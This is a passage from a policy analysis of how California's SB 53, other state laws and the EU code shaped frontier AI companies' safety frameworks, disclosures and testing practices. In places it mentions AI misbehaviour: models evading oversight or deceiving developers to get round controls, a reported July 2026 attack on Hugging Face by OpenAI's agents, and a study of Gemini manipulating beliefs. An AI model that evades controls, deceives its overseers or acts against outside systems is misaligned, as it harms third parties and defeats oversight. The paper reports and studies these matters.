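Much of what SB 53 requires was already common. The twelve frameworks that METR compared in December 2025 all covered safeguards for deployed models, accountability and future updates, and nine set capability thresholds. California's legislature acknowledged this in the law, writing that major developers had "already voluntarily established" such frameworks as an industry best practice. The legislature wanted a law because some developers' reports were inconsistent or insufficient.

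Internal use is the main exception. METR's list of nine common elements has no separate entry for it, whereas SB 53 has two requirements for it. A framework must describe how the company reviews risks before using a model extensively internally, and how it manages the danger that such a model will evade oversight. If the law had an effect, it should be easiest to see in internal use.

The Future of Life Institute suggested that safety frameworks became more complete because legal deadlines were approaching. If so, new versions should appear around the time the legal duties take effect and cover what those duties require.

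| Company | New versions, August to December 2025 | New versions, January to July 2026 | Relevant content by mid-2026 | Matching duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | None | February, April (two), May and July | Central records of AI development work, checked with AI | SB 53 on internal use |
| Google DeepMind | September | April | Internal deployment | SB 53 on internal use |
| Meta | None | April | Loss of control; internal use; summaries for the authorities | SB 53 on all three |
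| OpenAI | None | None by June | Internal safeguards, already in its April 2025 version | SB 53 on internal use, which came later |
| xAI | August | None by June | No rule on internal use | None for internal use |

Meta's changes match the law most closely. Its 2025 framework covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, according to METR's comparison. California's SB 53 also counts a model evading the control of its developer or user as a catastrophic risk, and by mid-2026 Meta had provisions on loss of control. Meta's promise to send the authorities summaries of internal risks closely resembles a requirement in SB 53.

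Some additions have other causes. By September 2025, Google DeepMind's framework covered harmful manipulation, which SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk does not include. Google had signed the EU code the month before, so European rules may have played a part, though the company could also have acted on its own research. Anthropic's framework commits the company to third-party audits, which none of the state laws required at the time. SB 53 only requires a company to describe how it uses third parties.

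OpenAI and xAI are harder to assess. Neither company changed its best-known framework between when SB 53 took effect and June 2026. OpenAI already had a rule on internal use, so it may have had less to add. Both companies may still have complied with the law, because a developer can meet its duties with a separate compliance document.

SB 53 has had less visible effect on the security of model weights. Nearly every framework covered weight security before 2026, and the law gives companies no reason to promise a higher level. Google DeepMind and Anthropic didn't commit to the strictest controls in their 2026 frameworks. The legal duty to describe security therefore seems to have kept companies describing it without making them equally strict.

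SB 53 may also have discouraged strong promises, because it enforces whatever companies choose to promise. A large developer that fails to follow its own framework now faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, where before it risked only embarrassment. A company may lawfully weaken a promise if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic dropped its unilateral pause commitment less than eight weeks after the law took effect. It gave other reasons, and what it stood to lose by pausing probably mattered far more than a possible fine.

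The effect on system cards should be easier to measure. From January 2026, a frontier developer must publish its report by the day it releases a new model, and a system card can serve as that report. Publishing a card late, as happened with Grok 4, would now be illegal for a model above the computing threshold.

The law also removes some of the discretion that the White House commitments left to companies. OpenAI could decide for itself that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model, but SB 53 defines the term by the computing power used in training. Companies could still dispute whether the duty covers an early version, because it exempts releases whose main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Comparing release dates with system card dates since January 2026 would show whether the delays of 2025 have stopped.

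### Market access, home regulation or harmonisation

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California, so SB 53 is a local rule for them, much like a limit on fumes from a local factory. The additions on internal use show that a government can change process practices inside its own borders, which is consistent with trading-up theory. They don't show the California effect, in which a strict market changes the behaviour of foreign firms.

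Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta wrote their frameworks as company-wide policies, so these changes apply beyond California, and a customer in Brazil benefits from any improvement as much as one in San Francisco. This supports the argument that some process practices are hard to divide by country. For example, a developer that monitors its engineers' use of a new model can't limit the benefits to Californians.

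The EU is a better test of market access, because the American signatories are foreign firms that want to sell there. xAI agreed to the code's safety chapter on 31 July 2025 and issued a new framework in August. Google signed at about the same time, and Google DeepMind updated its own framework in September. The timing fits a response to the European rules, but three of the five companies published no new version that autumn, including Anthropic and OpenAI, which had signed the whole code.

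Rules that exist only in California or only in the EU can help separate the effects of California's law from those of the EU code. California's law calls for regular summaries of internal risks, and Meta promised something similar. METR notes that the EU code calls for "measurable" risk tiers. OpenAI and Google DeepMind are both covered by signatures to the code, but in mid-2026 the Future of Life Institute was still telling them to make their thresholds measurable. Its reviewers may have used a stricter standard than the AI Office would, and European enforcement had not yet begun. On this evidence, California's law had a clearer effect on company documents by June 2026 than the EU code did.

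American state laws may eventually put similar pressure on foreign firms. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says these laws apply to any developer above the thresholds whose models are available in the state, wherever the company is based. New York and Illinois also require large developers to file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. In the Illinois Senate's version, the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 over a full year, plus any unpaid fees, which is a much weaker barrier than refusing a car entry at the border.

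The laws show clearer signs of harmonisation. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, then signed amendments on 27 March 2026 that brought it closer to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). California, New York and Illinois all require frameworks to cover the same ten subjects in nearly the same words. The wording in New York and Illinois came from California, although CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, had suggested in July 2025 that the EU's safety chapter might shape expectations worldwide.

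The later laws are stricter in some respects. California gives developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours. The maximum penalty rises from $1 million per violation in California to $3 million for repeat violations in the other two states. Illinois also requires audits. The rules thus tightened modestly from one state to the next, and they are process rules, which trading-up theory expects to stay local.

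Industry also helped to shape the common standard. A California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysis, apparently of SB 53, lists Anthropic among the bill's supporters. Two business groups opposed the bill, and three others would oppose it unless it was amended. Anthropic's position resembles that of the German carmaker that wanted a Europe-wide rule on catalytic converters, because a developer that already publishes a framework gains when its rivals have to publish one too.

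Direct regulation at home therefore explains the 2026 additions on internal use better than market access does. Market access may explain some of the late 2025 changes. The states harmonised their laws, but that can't yet explain much of what companies did, because only California's law was in force when the companies revised their frameworks.

### The United States, Europe and China

A strict home law did not guarantee a good safety record. The French company Mistral scored lowest of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index, with 0.33 on a scale where an A is worth 4.0. The five American companies averaged 1.78 and the three Chinese companies averaged 0.74. But the American scores ranged from 0.65 for xAI to 2.66 for Anthropic, and xAI ranked below Z.ai and Alibaba.

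The index includes only one European company, so Mistral's result is weak evidence about Europe. If location made no difference and each company were equally likely to come last, Mistral would come last one time in nine. Mistral is also smaller than Google or Meta, publishes the weights of its best models and has leaders who, according to the Institute, consistently downplay frontier risk. Any of these could explain its score. The Institute also stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, two months before European enforcement began.

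All twenty companies that made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments promised to publish a safety framework, which allows a larger comparison. The December 2025 version of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists which of them had done so. The table groups the companies by headquarters location and leaves out general descriptions of AI governance and Samsung's framework for AI on its own devices.

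| Headquarters | Companies that made the promise | Published a framework for severe risks |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 11 | 9 |
| China | 3 | 0 |
| European Union | 1 | 0 |
| Elsewhere | 5 | 3 |

None of the four Chinese and European companies had published a framework. If location made no difference, the chance that all four would be among the eight companies without one is

(8 × 7 × 6 × 5) ÷ (20 × 19 × 18 × 17) = 1.4%.

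Location was therefore associated with keeping this promise, even before SB 53 took effect. But location overlaps with size, since the nine American companies that published frameworks include Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Magic, a much smaller American company, also published one, so size can't be the whole explanation. There are too few companies in each region to separate the effects of location, size and strategy.

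The comparison may also be unfair to Chinese companies. The Future of Life Institute cautions that they answer more to state rules and draft standards than to voluntary pledges, and that the ratings of Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai largely reflect the Chinese regulatory environment. An American-style framework partly substitutes for regulation, so a company that expects detailed orders from its government has less reason to write one. The Institute's reviewers nevertheless criticised this deference as "complete passivity" towards the most extreme risks.

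Chinese companies have made voluntary promises too. Z.ai is one of the three Chinese companies in the table, under its earlier name, Zhipu AI. A group of Chinese developers that included DeepSeek made separate safety commitments in December 2024. But by June 2026, neither set of promises had led Alibaba, DeepSeek or Z.ai to publish a framework.

This fits the legal explanation fairly well, because companies in both countries added what their own government required. Chinese content rules changed what Baidu and DeepSeek wrote in their usage policies, and California's rule on internal use changed what some American companies wrote in their frameworks. An important gap is that a Chinese company might follow strict internal procedures without publishing them, as Z.ai's survey answers suggest.

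The state laws may not cover the Chinese companies or Mistral. Crowell & Moring says only a handful of models exceed the computing threshold, although analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. As more foreign models cross the threshold, it will be easier to test whether access to American users can spread process rules. Open weights will complicate that test, because a state can fine a developer but can't easily stop people from downloading a model that is already public.

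### Enforcement up to December 2026

The European Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, obtain access to a model or have it recalled, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. A recall is much closer to barring a car from sale than anything in the state laws. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

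Only California's attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53. By December 2026 there was little public evidence of how strictly either authority would enforce its rules. Outsiders also have few ways to check compliance with the duties on internal use, because California exempts the companies' risk summaries and incident reports from its public records law. The state's first annual report on incidents is due from 1 January 2027 and will contain only anonymised totals.

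The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 shows how much may fall outside SB 53's reporting duty. The law defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Two require death or injury, and a third requires catastrophic harm, meaning more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage. As far as is publicly known, the attack caused no such harm.

In the fourth kind of incident, a model deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to produce that behaviour and in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Lawyers could argue over whether the attack meets that description. If it doesn't, the law did not require OpenAI to report one of the most serious known failures of internal control in 2026.

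The penalties are also small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is 0.2 per cent of the yearly revenue of the smallest company that counts as a large developer. If a company had promised defences against state hackers that cost $60 million a year, a single fine would be much cheaper than keeping the promise. Repeated fines, bad publicity or a customer's loss of trust might give the company a reason to keep it, but the company could also revise the promise and explain why.

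Independent audits could make it harder for a company to ignore its internal rules. Illinois is the only one of the three states to require them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), and they begin in 2028. In the Senate's version of the bill, auditors may see unredacted documents, and the company must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. An auditor, unlike a customer, could check whether staff reviewed a model's risks before using it widely. But the audit tests a company against the law and its own framework, so a company with vague rules may pass more easily than one with strict rules.

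## Practices that separate the explanations

A usage policy describes the product, costs little and is public, so its spread fits trading-up theory, the cost explanation and the visibility explanation equally well. Practices that combine these features differently are more useful for telling the explanations apart, such as a public process document, or a cheap product practice that few developers adopted.

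The table lists nine practices of this kind. The 2026 figures cover the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index. "At least" marks figures where the Institute credits certain companies with a practice but others may also have it. The earlier figures come from METR, Wan and colleagues, and the White House scorecard by Wang and colleagues. They cover different groups of companies, so only the figures in the last column can be compared directly.

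| Practice | Type | Cost | Visibility | Adoption by 2025 | Adoption by June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Process: rules for testing and safeguards | Low to write, high to follow | High: a public document | 12 of the 20 companies that promised one | 5 of 9 |
| System prompt, published | Product: shapes every answer | Low: the text already exists | High: anyone can read it | No comparable count | 2 of 9, one of them in part |
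| Behaviour specification | Product: describes how the model should act | Fairly low: staff time | High: anyone can read it | No comparable count | 2 of 9 |
| Whistleblower policy, published | Process: covers staff who report problems | Low to write | Mixed: outsiders can read it but can't see it work | No comparable count | 2 of 9 |
| Mark on images and audio | Product: part of the file | Low per file | Medium: software can detect it | 26 of 31 possible points (2024) | No comparable count |
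| Mark on text | Product: part of the answer | Low to compute, but may put users off | Medium: some marks need software | No comparable count | Google has one; Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Mistral don't |
| Bug bounty | Process: helps the developer find flaws | Medium: pays only for useful reports | High: the company has to advertise it | 7 or 8 of 16 (2024) | At least 4 of 9 |
| External testing | Process: outsiders look for dangers | High: can delay a release | Medium: depends on what the company reports | 5 of 13 named the evaluators they hired | At least 4 of 9 |
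| Human uplift trial | Process: measures danger in an experiment | Very high: needs volunteers and often a laboratory | Medium: depends on what the company reports | Occasional | None on a current flagship |

### Safety frameworks

Safety frameworks are the clearest counterexample to the simple prediction. They are process documents, since they govern how a company tests, secures and develops its models, yet they spread from one company in September 2023 to twelve in METR's December 2025 count.

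The cost and visibility explanations both predict this. A framework takes mostly staff time until a model reaches one of its danger thresholds, and researchers and journalists can easily check whether a company has a framework. The frameworks' contents also fit the cost explanation. All twelve address accountability, but only seven include a commitment to draw out a model's full abilities during testing, which takes skilled staff and computing time.

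The distinction between product and process is still somewhat useful within these documents. Although the documents are themselves a process practice, they more often address dangers from the product. Eleven of the twelve cover help with biological or chemical weapons, a danger that arises mostly when customers misuse a model. Six cover the automation of AI research, which would happen largely inside the developer.

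### System prompts and behaviour specifications

A system prompt is the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's first message. A behaviour specification is a longer account of how the developer wants the model to act, including when it should refuse a request. Customers can learn about the product from both, and neither costs much to publish. Explanations based on trading-up theory, cost and visibility all predict that developers would publish them.

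By June 2026, Anthropic was the only one of the nine companies the Future of Life Institute assessed that had published both a behaviour specification and system prompts. OpenAI had published a behaviour specification, xAI had released some system prompts, and the other six had published neither.

Wan and colleagues report more favourable results for 2025. They scored 13 companies on four indicators of model behaviour, including the system prompt and whether users could see the model's intermediate reasoning. The average was 67 per cent, and only Mistral scored zero. The two findings probably differ because Wan and colleagues used a looser standard, under which a company could earn points without publishing a full specification. Developers seem to have converged on saying something about how their models behave, but not on explaining it in detail.

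Publishing these documents can plausibly harm a company. A system prompt shows rivals how the company shaped its product, and a specification helps critics identify the model's failures. A defender of the cost explanation could count these harms as hidden costs. But if "cost" includes every way a document might harm its publisher, the explanation no longer predicts much, because it can account for any practice that failed to spread.

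### Whistleblower policies

A whistleblower policy sets out how staff can report dangerous or dishonest conduct and how the company will protect them. Anthropic and OpenAI had published theirs by June 2026. Meta and Google DeepMind had either given the Future of Life Institute details in its survey or published related material, such as a harassment policy with an anonymous hotline.

Trading-up theory correctly predicts low adoption of this policy, since it is a process practice. The cost explanation does worse, because the policy is cheap to write, although it may become expensive when an employee uses it. The visibility explanation has a mixed record. Publishing the policy lets a company show that it takes safety seriously, yet most companies did not publish one.

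Existing policies are strongest on reporting channels, including anonymous ones, and on which subjects staff may raise. They are weakest on how the company investigates a report and checks that the system works, where even the best policies scored at or near zero. A policy can also differ from practice. The Institute's reviewers thought Meta's policy was of reasonable quality, but marked Meta down for enforcing an agreement that barred someone from criticising the company.

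California's SB 53 has required large developers to give staff an anonymous way to report catastrophic risks since January 2026. A company can comply without publishing its policy, so the low count doesn't show that the other seven companies have no reporting channel.

### Marks on AI-generated content

Developers can mark a file to show that AI made it. C2PA, a standard from the industry's Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, attaches a signed record of where a file came from. A screenshot can lose that record, so some developers also hide a pattern in the image or sound itself. Both methods slightly change the product the customer receives.

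Marking AI-generated images and audio became widespread and received the highest score of any commitment on the White House scorecard. The practice did not spread widely to text, and OpenAI decided against using the text mark it had developed.

Both are product practices and neither needs much computing power, so neither the type of practice nor its computing needs explain the difference. Customers' wishes might explain it. A newspaper may want proof of where a picture came from, while someone who uses a chatbot to write a job application probably doesn't want the employer to know. As with military buyers and usage limits, this supports the mechanism behind trading-up theory but not its prediction about product practices.

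### Bounties, outside testers and uplift trials

Bounties, external tests and uplift trials differ mainly in cost. They all help a developer find dangers, but they change the product only if the developer acts on the results.

A bug bounty has to be visible to outsiders, because they can't claim a reward they don't know about. At the end of 2024, all six Frontier Model Forum members on the White House scorecard had a bounty that covered AI. The other ten signatories scored a total of two points on the two bounty indicators, so one or two of them also had a bounty.

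Bounty terms vary by developer. OpenAI's programme for GPT-5.5 rewards people who find a general method of defeating its biological safeguards, and Meta's bounties cover catastrophic risks, according to the Future of Life Institute. In 2025 Wan and colleagues gave OpenAI credit for describing its bounty in detail, but gave Anthropic none because it had left out key terms. The spread of bounties, a process practice, among the leading developers supports the visibility explanation over trading-up theory.

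External testing costs more and can delay a release. Several organisations tested GPT-5.5, including the biosecurity group SecureBio, Apollo Research and government institutes in the United States and Britain. Google also had outsiders test whether its Gemini models could help with weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. But when Wan and colleagues scored the companies, Google was among those that had not disclosed which evaluators they hired, so it is hard to judge the testers' expertise.

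More developers test their models for safety than make that testing independent. The Institute's reviewers noted that Google DeepMind and OpenAI offered their testers payment, and that almost no company had outsiders review the quality of its own safety tests. Paid testers can still be honest, and good testers need an income. But the leading developers adopted testing, which is easy to mention in a system card, and mostly left out independence, which would give outsiders power over the conclusions. The visibility and cost explanations both predict this pattern.

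A human uplift trial measures whether a model helps people do something dangerous. In one design, researchers randomly assign novices to two groups and give both the same laboratory tasks. One group can use only the internet, while the other can also use an AI model. If the second group does much better, the model has provided uplift. Panoplia Laboratories ran a trial of this kind with models that included Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the Frontier Model Forum coordinated and partly funded it. Anthropic ran two uplift trials for Claude Opus 4.6, one with PhD-level virology experts.

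By June 2026 none of the nine companies had reported an uplift trial on its current flagship. Anthropic's safety report for Opus 4.7 describes tests by experts and automated tests, but no trial. The best explanation is the burden of running trials, especially the delay that Anthropic mentioned when it rewrote its scaling policy. Visibility is a weaker explanation, because anyone who compares safety reports can see that the trials are missing. Another possible reason is that Anthropic had already decided to apply its stronger safeguards to Opus 4.7, so a further trial might not have changed what it did.

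Google ran a controlled experiment with people to measure whether Gemini 3.1 Pro could manipulate their beliefs. The largest odds ratio was 3.6, meaning that the odds of a change in belief were 3.6 times those in the comparison group. The result was the same for Gemini 3 Pro. This kind of study needs conversations but no laboratory, so the fact that Google ran one is consistent with the idea that expense and delay hold back the biological trials.

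### Practices that governments asked for

In the last column of the table, two of the nine companies had published system prompts and two had published behaviour specifications, while five had published a safety framework and at least four had a bug bounty or external testing. If product practices spread more easily than process practices, system prompts and behaviour specifications should be ahead.

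Government requests more closely match which practices spread. The 2023 White House commitments covered bounties, testing by outsiders, and marks on images and audio, and the 2024 Seoul commitments covered safety frameworks. All four practices reached most of the leading American developers. Neither set of commitments specifically covered published system prompts, behaviour specifications, whistleblower policies or uplift trials, and none of these reached more than two of the nine companies. Text marks also fit the pattern, since the White House commitment on marking covered only audio and visual content.

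Frameworks and whistleblower policies are the closest comparison. Both are process documents that take little effort to write and that anyone can read once they are published. Among the same nine companies, five had published a framework and two had published a whistleblower policy. A government request can explain this difference, but type, effort and visibility can't easily explain it because the two practices are similar in all three.

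There are good reasons for caution:

- Companies may agree to promises they already intend to keep. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks by the month of the Seoul summit, so the request explains at most the nine that came later. Those nine may also have been copying the leaders.
- A request did not always work. The White House asked for programmes against insider threats too, and only Anthropic disclosed one.
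- The pattern became apparent only after the practices had been counted, so it needs testing on a different list.

The failure on insider threats suggests that a request works better when outsiders can check the answer. Weight security provides some further evidence. Only five of the 16 White House signatories had disclosed anything about it by the end of 2024. In 2025, Wan and colleagues found that eight of 13 companies described measures against theft of their models, partly because some companies published new information after the researchers asked for it. Anthropic and Google were among the eight, although they had cited security as a reason for withholding other facts. The two groups of companies differ, so the figures don't measure a trend, but they suggest that public questions can lead companies to disclose information about a hidden practice.

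### Testing firm strategy

Wan and colleagues' 2025 scores also allow a test of firm strategy. The next table shows averages of those scores, with each company counting equally. "Risks and safeguards" covers ten indicators, including risk tests, outside evaluators and protection against theft. "Computing power" covers nine indicators, including hardware and energy use in training.

| Group | Companies | Overall score | Risks and safeguards | Computing power |
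|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum members | 5 | 38 | 46% | 9% |
| Non-members | 8 | 42 | 28% | 36% |
| Open weights | 5 | 50 | 36% | 40% |
| Closed weights | 8 | 35 | 34% | 17% |
| Mainly business customers | 4 | 68 | 60% | 58% |
| Business and consumer customers | 7 | 30 | 29% | 11% |
| Mainly consumers | 2 | 23 | 5% | 11% |

Forum members disclose more than other companies about risks and much less about how they train their models. Non-members vary widely in what they disclose about risks and safeguards. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs average 63 per cent, while Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI average 6 per cent. Forum members therefore disclose far more in this area than the other companies usually counted as their rivals.

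Membership itself may explain little of this, because companies that already cared about safety had more reason to join. Wan and colleagues know of no evidence that the Forum coordinates what its members disclose. The members' scores also differ from one another. OpenAI and Anthropic received the same score on 85 of the 100 indicators, but Meta matched each of the other four members on fewer than 70.

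Releasing model weights makes almost no difference to disclosure about risks. Disclosure varies widely among developers that release weights, with IBM and AI21 Labs averaging 75 per cent on risks and safeguards and Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta averaging 10 per cent.

Company scores differ most by type of customer. Part of this gap exists because all four companies that sell mainly to businesses wrote their own reports for the Index, which tends to raise scores. But the gap remains among the seven companies that wrote reports. The four business-focused companies average 68 points overall, while Google, Meta and OpenAI average 36.

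This finding still covers only a few companies. Amazon, one of the four that sell mainly to businesses, scored 39, two points below Google. The other three may have had less to hide. IBM put the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at about $10 million, and Writer put the cost of its models at $7 million to $8 million, both far below the reported cost of training GPT-4. A company with a smaller, cheaper model gives away less by explaining its methods and is less likely to have alarming test results to report.

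### What companies say about their reasons

IBM's advertising provides some direct evidence that business buyers matter. IBM says that "Enterprise AI demands enterprise-grade trust" and contrasts its models with others trained on pirated data, so it evidently believes that some customers will choose a supplier on these grounds. Another company with similar customers apparently drew the opposite conclusion about what they want. It declined to take part in the Index and told Wan and colleagues that this type of transparency was not appropriate for companies focused on business customers.

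The researchers suggest that businesses ask for more information because they take on some of a model's risks when they build it into their products. This is sensible, but the researchers did not survey buyers. The clearest documented demand from a large customer is still the Pentagon's demand for fewer limits.

Companies explain more openly why they withhold information. Anthropic gave the same answer for 27 of the 100 indicators, saying the information was proprietary and that it was protecting its competitive advantages and intellectual property. Google said that details of its computing power could reveal trade secrets and help people reverse-engineer its models, and that disclosing its training data could help someone tamper with that data to corrupt a model (data poisoning). The security arguments may partly be convenient excuses, but the commercial ones are easy to believe because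 a company gains little by sounding more self-interested than it is.

Self-interest also helps explain which product information companies publish. Twelve of the 13 companies reported tests of what their models could do, but only four tested for risks before release and reported the results at launch. Wan and colleagues point out that good capability results help sell a model, whereas a report on its risks might help someone sue. All 13 published their terms of use, which can help a company defend itself in court, and a change log, which helps customers keep up with new versions. Liability is unlikely to be the whole reason for the gap, because risk tests also cost more than a change log. But cost can't explain why so few companies publish their system prompts, which are already written. They may fear that publishing them would help rivals or critics.
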